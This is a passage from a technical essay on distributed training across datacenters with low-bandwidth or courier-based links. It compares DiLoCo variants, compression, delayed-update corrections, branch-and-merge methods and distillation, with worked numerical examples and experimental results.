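For example, suppose two weights are at (1, 2) and the loss is the sum of their squares. If z = (1, −1) and ε = 0.1, the two losses are 4.82 and 5.22, so g = −2. With η = 0.1, the weights move to (1.2, 1.8) and the loss falls from 5 to 4.68. But the first weight increased, whereas a step using the true gradient would have lowered both weights. This happens because g only measures the slope along one arbitrary line.

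That is tolerable with two weights, but with a trillion, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient (the typical cosine similarity is about one in a million), so each step achieves almost nothing. Computing g also takes only a third less compute than computing the full gradient, with its trillion numbers. According to Epoch AI, working backwards through the model to get gradients takes twice as much compute as running it forwards. The full gradient needs one run in each direction, equivalent to three forward runs, while g needs two.

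That is why researchers have used the method mainly for fine-tuning, including federated tuning, where many devices adapt a shared model. Malladi and colleagues, who introduced the best-known version for language models in 2023, argue that a pretrained model's loss is sensitive to relatively few directions, which makes a random direction far more likely to be useful. A model at the start of pretraining lacks this advantage. In the reference run, even a 0.5 Mb/s link could carry thousands of these numbers a second, but the sites couldn't compute them nearly fast enough to train a model from scratch.

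### What compression does for the reference run

The number of exchanges that fit into 90 days depends on the cap and the bits per weight. As before, this assumes the sites keep training during each transfer.

| Bits per weight | Cap of 0.5 Mb/s | Cap of 10 Mb/s | Cap of 100 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | none | 4 | 48 |
| 4 | none | 19 | 194 |
| 2 | 1 | 38 | 388 |
| 0.22 (Covenant-72B's settings) | 17 | 355 | 3,554 |

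The last row probably isn't a solution. At 0.5 Mb/s, the cap that makes stealing the weights take a year, 17 exchanges would mean more than 43,000 steps in each round. Covenant's settings worked with 30 steps a round and several thousand rounds. A site that sends 1.6% of its entries in each of 17 rounds can send at most 27% of them in the whole run, so error feedback has too few rounds to send the rest.

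Two bits per weight is a more realistic guess for long rounds, because the best density had already reached 50% at 250 steps. On that assumption, a link capped at 100 Mb/s would allow 388 exchanges, compared with 90 for a daily courier. A link of about 23 Mb/s would allow the same number as the courier. But a thief could copy out the 16-bit weights through that slower link in eight days, even without compressing them, so a security team would probably not accept it.

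With couriers, compression barely matters: even an update of no size at all would make the 9.5-hour round only about 5% shorter.

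## Letting sites continue while updates are in transit

While the drives travel, the sites can either wait, which leaves their chips idle, or keep training and apply an update that is thousands of steps old when it arrives.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a delivery takes 12 hours, which leaves some margin over the 9.5 hours budgeted earlier. In the reference run, waiting for it would cost this much:

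| | One exchange a day | One exchange a week |
|---|---|---|
| Time each site spends waiting | 12 of 24 hours (50%) | 12 of 168 hours (7%) |
| Steps between exchanges (H) | 4,320 | 56,160 |
| Steps completed in 90 days | 388,800 | about 722,000 |
| Days needed for all 777,600 steps | 180 | 97 |

If sites exchange updates daily and wait while the updates are in transit, four sites do only as much work as two running continuously, unless the developer uses the waiting time for something else, such as generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. Weekly exchanges waste little time, but they make H 28 times the longest fixed interval in the published tests.

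According to the scaling curves of Charles and colleagues, losing half the compute raises the loss by about 3%, and losing 7% of it raises the loss by about 0.3%. Waiting for a daily courier uses up half the compute time, so sites should keep training if late updates raise the loss by less than about 3%. The true threshold is a little lower, because waiting also halves H and so reduces replica drift. With a weekly courier, waiting loses only 7% of the compute, so sites should probably wait.

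On a network link, the saving depends on how long the transfer takes compared with the computing. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, give the length of a round as

waiting: computing + transfer + outer update

continuing: computing, or transfer + outer update, whichever is longer

In one experiment, four machines connected at 0.5 Gb/s trained a model with half a billion parameters. Each round required 52 seconds of computing and 49 seconds of transfer. It lasted 101 seconds when the machines waited for the transfer to finish, and 54 seconds when they kept training during it. A 12-hour delivery of updates would likewise fit inside a day of training.

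### Streaming DiLoCo

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025), sites exchange the model in fragments of a few layers, each on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, sites send one at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. This spreads out the traffic without changing the total. To reduce the total, the sites send their pseudo-gradients as 4-bit numbers.

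The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the average arrives, each site applies the outer optimizer to the fragment as it stood after the previous exchange, then blends the result with its current version:

new fragment = α × local version + (1 − α) × merged version

With α = 0 the site discards everything the fragment learned during the transfer, and with α = 0.5 it keeps half.

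A one-billion-parameter model trained with two replicas reached a loss of 2.45 after 250 billion tokens, the same as with ordinary training, while exchanging 11 TB of data instead of 4,418 TB. Each transfer had to finish within one training step. In separate tests on a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues advise a limit of five steps, because longer delays hardly improve chip utilization.

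Ten steps of the reference run take 100 seconds, while a 12-hour delivery takes as long as 4,320 steps. Splitting the update into fragments doesn't reduce a courier's delay, because the courier carries the whole model at once and every fragment would be equally late. Fragments do reduce the delay on a capped link. At four bits per value, the reference pseudo-gradient takes 11 hours to send through a 100 Mb/s cap, so it arrives 4,000 steps late. If the developer splits it into 24 fragments, each takes 28 minutes to send and arrives 167 steps late. However, the SL5 draft would probably not allow a link that fast.

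### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Streaming DiLoCo still needs every site to take part in every exchange. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, dropped this requirement. Its system consists of several "learners", each a group of chips with its own replica and data, and a "syncer", a program on ordinary processors that holds the shared weights and the outer optimizer's state. It works as follows:

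1. Each learner trains without pause. After every step it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since its last update to each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due for an exchange, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. In most of the experiments, the minimum was one.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits slightly longer for others. This is the grace window.
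4. The syncer fetches the fragment from the learners that have reported, merges the copies and applies the outer optimizer.
5. It sends the new fragment to all learners, which overwrite their own copy and carry on.

Fast learners process more data than slow ones, so the syncer gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

A learner that processed 100 million tokens in 24 steps gets twice the weight of one that processed 50 million in 12. It also gets twice the weight of one that processed 100 million in 48 smaller steps, because smaller batches give noisier updates.

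The team also changed how the syncer averages pseudo-gradients. Pseudo-gradients from different learners are nearly perpendicular, so plain averaging shortens the update. The syncer instead averages their lengths and directions separately, which keeps the update at full length for any number of learners. This made little difference with eight learners, but with 16 it raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6.

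A learner that drops out gets a weight of zero. After a short absence, it resumes with slightly old model weights and catches up through the normal updates. After a long absence, it copies the model weights and inner optimizer state from another learner, then applies the updates the syncer has sent in the meantime.

### What Decoupled DiLoCo achieved

The team trained ordinary models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and mixture-of-experts models that use 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token, mostly with eight learners. The results were close to those of ordinary data parallelism. The 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.8 on image tasks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 with data parallelism.

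To test resilience, the team trained the same model while removing and restoring chips on a simulated schedule. The schedule represented 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. Eight learners used 88% of their chip time for useful steps. Ordinary training used 58%, even though it could continue without failed chips. Quality hardly changed in either case.

Another experiment mixed two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest and some extra variation added. It used a 2-billion-parameter model:

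| When the syncer merges | Useful chip time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight learners report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one reports, plus the grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Merging updates as they trickled in badly damaged the model, and a short wait to collect several at once repaired it.

The longest-distance run trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the run used links of 2 to 5 Gb/s and was more than 20 times faster than training with conventional methods. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved the bandwidth that conventional training needs.

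The team also gave the 5-billion-parameter models identical fine-tuning, the controlled comparison that INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B lacked. On GSM8K, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 35.4% and the conventionally trained model scored 23.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they scored 18.6% and 21.4%, respectively. This is good evidence that the nanochat failure doesn't extend to the whole DiLoCo family.

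But the learners exchanged each fragment every 24 steps and received it back within two steps. In the reference run, that would mean an exchange every four minutes and a delay of at most 20 seconds. With couriers, the overwriting in step 5 would also waste too much training. A site that received its update after 12 hours would discard 4,320 of every 8,640 steps, so it would gain nothing by training while it waited.

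### What a late update does to the outer optimizer

Applying updates even one round late can make DiLoCo unstable. Suppose a weight's best value is 0 and each round of local training brings it there, so that its pseudo-gradient equals its value at the start of the round. With the standard DiLoCo settings (η = 0.7, μ = 0.9) and no delay, the weight starts successive rounds at 1, −0.33, −0.46, −0.17 and 0.03, settling toward 0. If each pseudo-gradient arrives one round late, the weight starts them at 1, 1, −0.33, −2.23, −2.87, −0.69 and 3.68, and the swings keep growing. This happens because the outer optimizer corrects for where the weight was a round earlier, and momentum repeats the correction.

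In this model, the outer learning rate has to stay below the following limits for the weight to settle:

| Outer momentum, μ | No delay | One round late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 0.25 |

The model is too pessimistic for weights that barely affect the loss, because local training moves them only part of the way to their best values. It is probably about right for weights that strongly affect the loss, once a site has trained alone for thousands of steps.

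In *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025) trained a 500-million-parameter model on two replicas with H = 30. Applying every average one round late raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.01. Cutting the outer learning rate to a quarter of its value lowered the loss to 2.73. *Asynchrony begets Momentum, with an Application to Deep Learning* (2016) explains part of the effect. Delay acts like additional momentum, so the best explicit momentum setting is lower and can be negative.

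Updates that arrive separately cause a related problem. Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, studied a version of DiLoCo in which a server applies each site's pseudo-gradient as soon as it arrives. Suppose four sites send identical pseudo-gradients, the momentum v starts at zero and μ = 0.9. If the server averages them, the weights move by 1.9 times the pseudo-gradient, multiplied by the outer learning rate. If it applies them one after another, the weights move by 12.1 times. Dividing the learning rate by four still leaves 3.0 times, and applying the updates separately also makes older momentum fade faster. In tests, this version did clearly worse than ordinary DiLoCo even when all the machines ran at the same speed. Applying updates separately is probably also why Decoupled DiLoCo did so badly without its grace window.

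### Corrections for staleness

The simplest correction is to give old updates less weight. Liu and colleagues tried dividing each pseudo-gradient by the square root of one plus its staleness, and discarding the oldest ones, but neither helped much. Their own method updated the momentum less often and gave slower machines fewer steps per round. With models of up to 150 million parameters, it performed as well as ordinary DiLoCo for the same number of updates.

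Delay compensation estimates what the gradient would be at the current weights. For a loss of w², the slope at w = 1 is 2. If w has since moved to 0.6, the correction adds the curvature (2) times the change in w (−0.4) and gets 1.2, the exact slope at 0.6. Real models have too many weights to compute the curvature, so researchers approximate it from the squared gradient. Liu and colleagues found that this barely helped either. *Cross-region Model Training with Communication-Computation Overlapping and Delay Compensation* (2025) reports that its method, which uses a related correction, has better accuracy and speed than Streaming DiLoCo. The estimate is reliable only when the weights have moved a short distance, so I don't expect it to work after 4,320 steps.

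Momentum look-ahead makes the correction in advance. Each machine uses the momentum to estimate where the weights will go next and computes its gradient there. Hakimi, Barkai and colleagues used this to train image-recognition models on 64 machines with almost no loss of accuracy in *Taming Momentum in a Distributed Asynchronous Environment* (2019). Ajanthan and colleagues later adapted it to DiLoCo. Trying it adds no overhead to a courier-based run, because every site already stores the outer momentum.

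Kale and colleagues instead use an "eager" method, in which each site averages its own newest pseudo-gradient with the other sites' previous ones. This brought the loss down to 2.69, close to the 2.67 without delay, and updates two rounds late gave 2.73. But the fresh share of each average falls from half with two replicas to a quarter with four. In the one-weight model with μ = 0.9, eager updates raise the limit on the outer learning rate from 0.25 to 0.77 with two sites, but only to 0.42 with four.

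LACCO avoids old updates by keeping two versions of the model at every site. While the pseudo-gradient from one version is in transit, the site trains the other. Each update to the main version combines one round from each, so a daily courier would give 45 main updates in 90 days instead of 90. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues compared the methods with four replicas. The table shows how far each ended above the loss of ordinary DiLoCo, which waits:

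| Method | 134 million parameters, H = 30 | 500 million, H = 30 | 134 million, H = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain delay | +5.3% | +4.6% | +6.1% |
| Eager | +2.0% | +0.7% | +3.2% |
| LACCO | +0.9% | +0.2% | +2.9% |

The penalty for the better methods shrinks as models grow but increases with the interval. The methods weren't retuned for each interval, which may explain some of the increase.

### Gossip averaging

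In gossip averaging, each site averages its weights with only some of the others. Suppose four sites have values of 1, 3, 5 and 7 for the same weight. If the first two average their values, and so do the last two, the sites hold 2, 2, 6 and 6. If each site then averages with one from the other pair, all four reach 4, the overall average. In a real run, the weights keep changing between exchanges, so the sites never agree exactly.

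With couriers, pairing reduces deliveries from 12 a day to four, so fewer copies of sensitive data are in transit. It doesn't shorten the wait, because the drives travel at the same time either way.

In Factored Gossip DiLoCo, Koneputugodage and colleagues split the exchange into a part that can overlap with training and an optional part that makes the sites wait. Only the overlapping part suits a courier. At the end of a round, each site applies the outer optimizer to only its own pseudo-gradient, sends the resulting weights and starts the next round from them. By the end of that round, the other sites' weights have arrived. The site averages all of them and applies its newest pseudo-gradient to the average.

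This is almost the same calculation as DiLoCo, and sites never use out-of-date pseudo-gradients. Unlike in DiLoCo, each site starts a round from its own version of the weights, which makes the pseudo-gradients noisier. With 1.5 billion parameters and eight replicas, the loss after 10 billion tokens was 1.4% above DiLoCo's at H = 100, 0.7% at H = 500 and 0.5% at H = 1,000.

Here the quality lost by never waiting shrank as the interval grew, whereas with LACCO and eager updates it increased. But DiLoCo itself did badly at the longer intervals, so there was less quality to lose. The maximum Jensen–Shannon distance between the sites' predictions also rose from 0.34 at H = 100 to 0.49 at H = 1,000, while DiLoCo's rose only from 0.21 to 0.27.

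### What to try first with a courier

I would start with this overlapped averaging, because it is the only method here with results for a full-round delay at H = 1,000. However, a daily courier would make rounds more than eight times as long as those in that test, and the largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters. LACCO is a reasonable second choice, since a site that relies on couriers has plenty of time to move the extra copy of the model in and out of memory.

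Whichever method the developer chooses, some precautions are cheap:

- **Lower the outer momentum and learning rate.** If updates arrive a round late, the one-weight model suggests starting with μ at 0.5 or less and η below 0.5, then tuning both.
- **Merge once a day, at a fixed time.** The sites should average all the drives that have arrived, weighted by tokens, and never apply them one at a time. They also need to agree on which drives count, or their shared weights will differ. A message of a few bytes over the capped link is enough for that.
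- **Keep the work done during the delivery.** If an update arrives in the middle of a round, the site can add the difference between the merged weights and the weights it sent. Say it sent a weight of 0.80, the merged value is 0.70 and its own copy has since moved to 0.75. The new value is 0.75 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.65, whereas overwriting would give 0.70 and lose the latest progress.
- **Be ready to stop and resynchronize.** If the sites' predictions drift apart, they can wait for one delivery and restart from identical weights. Doing this weekly costs 7% of the computing time. Kale and colleagues saw no benefit from periodic averaging, but their rounds had at most 500 steps.

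The single-cluster experiment proposed earlier can test all of this if the software delays each average by 4,320 steps. For comparison, the developer should include a run that pauses training until each update arrives, with H = 4,320 and half as many total steps. If training during transit doesn't produce better results than pausing, the sites should wait for the drives.

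## Training separate specialist models and joining them at the end

When sites exchange data by courier, every exchange during training either leaves chips idle or makes updates stale. A developer can avoid most of this by letting each site train its own model for weeks and joining the models at the end. Models trained separately from scratch almost certainly can't be averaged, so these methods start every site from a shared model, and many join the results by something other than plain averaging.

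### One seed, several branches

*Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) set out the procedure that later methods adapt:

1. Train one model, the seed, on a broad mix of text.
2. Send a copy to each site.
3. Train each copy, now a branch, on a different kind of text, such as code or law, with no contact between sites.
4. Join the branches.

The developer first has to decide how to divide the text. The simplest way is by source, but software can also group documents by meaning. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) sorted a web corpus into 16 such groups.

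The last step, combining the models, can be done in several ways. Averaging the branches' weights produces a single model of the original size, but in *Branch-Train-Merge* this performed poorly when every branch counted equally. An ensemble runs several branches on the same text and averages their predicted probabilities, giving more weight to branches that have predicted the text well so far. Seto and colleagues send each document to the one branch whose training text it most resembles.

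*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines the branches into one mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. The branches' feedforward parts become the experts, and the developer averages the remaining weights across branches. The developer then adds a router, a small network that picks the experts for each token, and trains the whole model. Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang (2025), in *MIXTUREKIT*, note that training only the router takes less compute but gives slightly worse results.

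With four branches, the options compare like this:

| Way of joining | Weights to store | Computing per token | Training after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | one model | one model | none |
| Ensemble | four models | up to four models | none |
| One branch per request | four models | one model | none |
| Mixture of experts | about three models | depends on the number of active experts | router, often everything |

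Sending each request to one branch suits isolated sites unusually well because each branch can stay where it was trained. The outer network only has to carry text, and no weights need to be sent after the seed model is distributed. The drawback is that a question about software patents can go to the code branch or the law branch, but not both.

### Experts trained against a frozen anchor

Branch-Train-MiX needs a final round of training on everyone's data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, removed that requirement because they wanted to serve organisations that cannot share their data. Their method works as follows:

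1. Train a seed on public text.
2. At each site, build a model with two experts per layer, both copied from the seed. Freeze one of them, the anchor, along with the attention layers, and train only the other expert and its part of the router.
3. Put all the experts side by side with one copy of the anchor, and stack the router parts into a single router.

Because each new expert learns to work with the same anchor, the experts also work reasonably well with each other. But the routers never learn to choose between two new experts, so Shi and colleagues bias the routing slightly against each of them, which makes the model use the anchor when the choice is unclear.

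The seed model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, and each expert was trained on another 50 billion. A model joining the anchor with three new experts (mathematics, code and educational text) averaged 47.8 over 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the seed, 43.4 for an ensemble and 39.6 for plain averaging. Without the anchor, the joined model scored 38.8. A mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the data scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much.

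This is a good result for sites that exchange nothing during training. The comparison with Branch-Train-MiX, which scored 40.0, is less informative because Shi and colleagues restricted its final training to public text. An SL5 developer would not face this restriction, because it can deliver any text to any site.

### Why the seed matters and how long it takes

Branches from the same seed model tend to stay close enough for their average to work (the linear mode connectivity described earlier). In the *Branch-Train-Merge* experiments, averaging branches trained without a seed model gave a perplexity in the thousands, which is too high for the model to be useful.

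Other ways of joining specialists work better when the starting checkpoints differ. In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) trained three specialists with 410 million parameters and joined them with a router that blends their predictions. The joined model's loss was 10.4% below the seed's when all three started from the same checkpoint, and 9.4% below when they started from different ones. But those checkpoints all came from a single training run, so the specialists still shared some early training. Seto and colleagues skipped the seed in models with 1.3 billion parameters, and the results were much worse than ordinary training even though each document went to a single branch. Without the seed, each branch had to learn the basics of language from its own small share of the text.

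Training the seed model takes up a large part of the run. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, the best share was 40–60% of the total compute for an ensemble and 60–70% for averaging. Seto and colleagues fitted a scaling law to hundreds of training runs to find the best point to split. For a fixed compute budget and 16 branches, the law predicted that a 1.3-billion-parameter seed should train on 340 billion of 720 billion tokens, and a 2.7-billion-parameter seed on 220 billion, about 63% of the tokens the same budget allows at that size. The split models scored 1.5–2% better on question-answering tests than models trained the ordinary way.

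A developer with limited bandwidth between datacenters might settle for matching ordinary training instead of getting the best result. At 1.3 billion parameters, a seed of about 40 billion tokens, or 31 per parameter, was enough to do so. Seto and colleagues found that the minimum seed grows roughly in proportion to model size, at least for small models. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need 31 trillion tokens before splitting. A run at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has only 20 trillion in total, so it would end before the model could be split.

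That extrapolation spans a several-hundredfold difference in model size and assumes 16 branches. Four branches would need a shorter seed, because each gets a larger share of the training that remains. The estimate may also be much too high for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its weights on each token. Even so, the trend is unfavourable for very large models.

One site has to train the seed model because ordinary pretraining exchanges gradients at every step. The sites could train it together by averaging their copies once a day, but then the plan would depend on long intervals between averages, which are untested and which branching was supposed to avoid.

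### Branching after pretraining

A developer that already has a pretrained model mostly avoids the seed problem. The sites can then divide up the later stages of training, as in most of the work from 2026.

In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added four experts, for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, to a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model. The mathematics and code branches went through mid-training (more pretraining on specialised text), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the other two had only fine-tuning. As in FlexOlmo, each branch trained alongside a frozen anchor. Keeping the attention layers frozen hurt the later stages, so the team unfroze the shared layers step by step and averaged them at the end. Training the router required only 5% of the fine-tuning data.

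| Method | Overall score | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 11.8 |
| Separate experts, joined by a router | 49.1 | 49.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 32.1 |
| Joint retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.6 |
| Joint retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| Weight averaging, branches without mid-training | 36.9 | 25.1 |
| Weight averaging, branches with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.4 |

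The joined model scores close to full retraining overall, but almost ten points lower on code. The last row shows the risk of training branches for a long time. After mid-training, the branches had diverged so much that their average was far worse than the model they all started from.

Averaging works when branches stay close to the seed. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, Choi and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on 136 tasks. They measured each task's gradient at the seed, found the directions in which the gradients differed most, and used these to sort the tasks into four groups. They then trained a separate branch on each group and averaged the branches once at the end, weighting each by its number of tokens. The merged model averaged 57.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 54.3 for joint training on the same data. With 7 billion parameters and 1.6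 million examples, the method matched or beat joint training.

Their explanation is that conflicting tasks pull the weights to opposite sides of a good value, and averaging brings them back. Suppose the loss for a weight w is w², and two branches end at 0.5 and −0.3, with losses of 0.25 and 0.09, or 0.17 on average. The averaged weight is 0.1, with a loss of 0.01. Averaging therefore lowers the loss by 0.16, which equals the variance of the two weights. In general, the reduction is half the curvature of the loss times the variance, so branches that differ along directions of high curvature gain most from averaging, provided they are still in the same basin.

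Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, show what happens when that condition fails. They fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and another on code alone. As they gave the code branch more weight in the average, the score on a mathematics test fell from about 85 to below 50, and no mixture matched both specialists. The drop in accuracy along the straight line between the branches suggests that training on a single objective had taken them into incompatible regions. When they merged a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly, the result mostly behaved like whichever had more weight, regardless of what the prompt asked for.

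Their remedy is to train each branch on a mixture of subjects. With 70% of its own subject and 30% of the other, the branches kept good scores in both over a wide range of merging weights. The full method repeats this over several rounds, each starting from the best merged model of the previous round, with each branch's data adjusted according to how the trial merges performed. It beat the other merging methods on average with both models tested, at 4 and 7 billion parameters, but only in supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples per branch.

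This result can be reconciled with Choi and Kim's advice to separate conflicting data. Their four branches had 34 tasks each on average, so none was trained on a single objective. Both results make sense if differences between branches help until the branches leave the shared basin. A developer would therefore give each site a main subject and a substantial share of everything else.

### Distillation between sites

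The sites can also join their models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate teacher models. In the simplest form, each site's specialist writes answers and the student trains on them, so the sites need to send only text. At four bytes a token, even a link capped at 0.5 Mb/s could carry about 1.3 billion tokens a day.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this form is weak because the student trains only on the teacher's text. Once the student makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that its training never covered. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers instead. At each point, a teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and the student adjusts its predictions towards them.

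Sending these probabilities between sites would be wasteful. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the predictions for 31 million tokens take up 2 TB, as much as the whole reference model. It makes more sense to copy each teacher's weights to the student's site once and distil there. The teachers don't all have to fit in the chips' memory at once. Solar Open 2's developers distilled twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters into one model by keeping all twelve in ordinary server memory and loading one at a time onto the chips.

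The largest example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company trained separate specialists by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distilled them into a single model. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. The method therefore works at the scale of the reference run, at least after pretraining.

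*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) has the best measurement of how much of the specialists' improvement survives. It starts the student from a merge of six specialists, then concentrates on questions that the specialists can answer and the student can't. The student kept 97.0% of the specialists' average improvement, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. This method also needs a shared seed, because the initial merge only works if the specialists branched from the same model. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) found that a plain average of the specialists, before any distillation, matched what the base model reached after 200 distillation updates. However, average scores can hide failures in individual subjects, and *P²-MOPD* (2026) warns that distillation can leave one subject far behind and that continuing it can weaken an ability the merged model already had.

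Distillation can also run during pretraining. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018), two groups of 128 GPUs each trained a language model, periodically exchanged copies, and trained each model partly to match the other's predictions. Ordinary training had stopped getting faster beyond 128 GPUs, and this method, called codistillation, cut the training time substantially. The two models can have different weights, so drift between them matters much less than it does when weights are averaged.

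A courier could easily carry the copies, but each site would have to run the other sites' models on its own training text. A training step takes about as much compute as three forward runs, so using three teachers would double the compute per step. *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) also reports mixed results with more than two models. Codistillation might be worth testing with two sites, but the evidence is old and comes from much smaller models.

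### What specialisation costs

A branch trained only on code misses anything useful it could have learned from other text. Kumaresan compared three joined specialists with one model that trained on all three subjects for the same total number of steps. Their overall losses were nearly equal, at 2.218 and 2.229. But on fiction, the single model had a lower loss than the fiction specialist, 2.083 compared with 2.219. The specialist had trained on as much fiction, so training on science and code apparently helped the single model.

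Branches also lose some of the seed model's abilities. Shi and colleagues' code expert scored 30.0% on MMLU, close to guessing, compared with 57.0% for the seed. A router can make up for this by sending general questions to other models, but answers to questions that need both code and general knowledge may still be worse.

The joined model is usually larger than the seed model, which complicates comparisons. FlexOlmo's seed had 7 billion parameters, while the full model with eight experts has 37 billion and uses 20 billion on each token. Kumaresan's joined model runs all three specialists on every token. Kumaresan also trained a single model of about the same total size on all the data. It improved on the best specialist by 10.9%, compared with 7.7% for the joined model. If the developer can afford to serve a larger model, training a single model of that size on all the data may be a better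 use of the compute.

All the controlled comparisons here that give a model size used seed models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, less than a hundredth the size of the reference model. They also mostly started from dense models, which use every weight for every token. A trillion-parameter model is more likely to be a mixture of experts already, and joining four of those is a different problem from joining dense models.

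### How to detect a failed merge

Before joining the branches, a developer can run a basic test on each pair by looking for a loss barrier, which is a rise in loss along the straight line between the two models' weights. Choi and Kim found no barrier between any two of their four branches, or between any branch and the merged model. If a barrier does appear, the developer should use a router or distillation instead of averaging.

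Training loss is a poor measure of how well a merge has worked. Choi and Kim's merged model had a much higher loss on the training data than the jointly trained one, yet it did better on the benchmarks. The planner should instead test the merged model on held-out tasks in every subject and compare it with both the seed and the specialist for that subject, since a score below the seed's in any subject means the merge has done damage.

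The scores need to be separate because an average can hide a complete failure. Kumaresan joined specialists in Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code three times with different random seeds. In one of the three runs, the router sent 99.8% of the Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist. Perplexity on Yoruba stayed at 41.5, although the Yoruba specialist could reach 7.7. The joined model still beat the best single specialist by 6% on average. Counting how much text from each subject goes to each expert would reveal this failure, as well as dead experts, which receive almost no text. Chamma and colleagues describe the usual remedy, an extra term in the loss that rewards an even spread of text across experts.

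For models with a brief mode and a reasoning mode, comparing answer lengths between the two is a quick test of the merge. If the lengths are about the same, the merge has lost the distinction between the modes.

These tests are most useful well before training ends. Kumaresan's joined model improved as the specialists trained for up to 5,000 steps, then got worse. By 20,000 steps, it had lost about a sixth of its improvement over the seed. Freezing the first four layers reduced this decline. A developer can have couriers bring copies of all branches to one site every week or two for a trial merge while the branches keep training. If the trial merges start to get worse, the developer can still stop training or restart the branches from the last good merge.

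### The reference run with four branches

The reference run has 360 site-days of compute (four sites for 90 days). If it starts from nothing, one site has to train the seed while the other three do something else. The table shows the effect for different seed sizes.

| Seed's share of the compute | Seed and branches within 90 days | Compute used within 90 days | Time to use all 360 site-days |
|---|---|---|---|
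| 10% | 28 + 62 days | 277 site-days | 117 days |
| 50% | 72 + 18 days | 144 site-days | 225 days |
| 70% | 81 + 9 days | 116 site-days | 279 days |

One site alone would provide 90 site-days. With a seed of 50%, in the middle of the range the small experiments support, four sites therefore do only 1.6 times the work of one. Each branch also gets only 90 days of training at a single site, 72 as part of the seed and 18 on its own subject. Branching is a poor way to pretrain the reference model from scratch, unless a trillion-parameter model needs a much smaller seed than these experiments suggest.

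The picture is much better if a trillion-parameter seed already exists, for example because the largest site pretrained it earlier. All four sites can then work on later stages for nearly the whole 90 days. One possible plan, with some slack, has three rounds of 25 days:

- Couriers take the 2 TB seed from one site to the other three.
- Each site trains on its main subject, with perhaps 30% of its data from the others.
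- After each round, couriers bring the branches to the central site, which tests several merges. After the first two rounds, they take the best merged model back as the next seed.
- After the third round, the central site distils the four branches into the merged model.

This takes 18 deliveries instead of the 1,080 needed for daily exchange. Each journey takes 9.5 hours, so the sites would wait about two and a half days in total, which leaves 12 days for testing and distillation.

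Branches may no longer merge after 25 days. Kim and colleagues used much smaller rounds, and when Morrison and colleagues averaged models after mid-training, the averages collapsed. The first round will therefore test whether merging works. If it fails, the developer still has four working specialists and can join them with a router or by distillation, so the main loss is a chance to realign the branches. The developer would lose much more if an average failed in the middle of pretraining.

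The work can be split into more than four subjects. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) summarises earlier work in which the best number of experts grew with the amount of data and compute. A site can train several specialists one after another, or side by side on parts of its hardware. DeepSeek's use of more than ten teachers suggests that a final distillation can combine that many specialists.

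## Reinforcement learning across sites that cannot share weights quickly

After pretraining, the sites can share the work of reinforcement learning. This stage suits slow links better than pretraining because most of the computing goes into generating rollouts, which are only text. The hard part is keeping the model that generates them up to date.

### How the work divides

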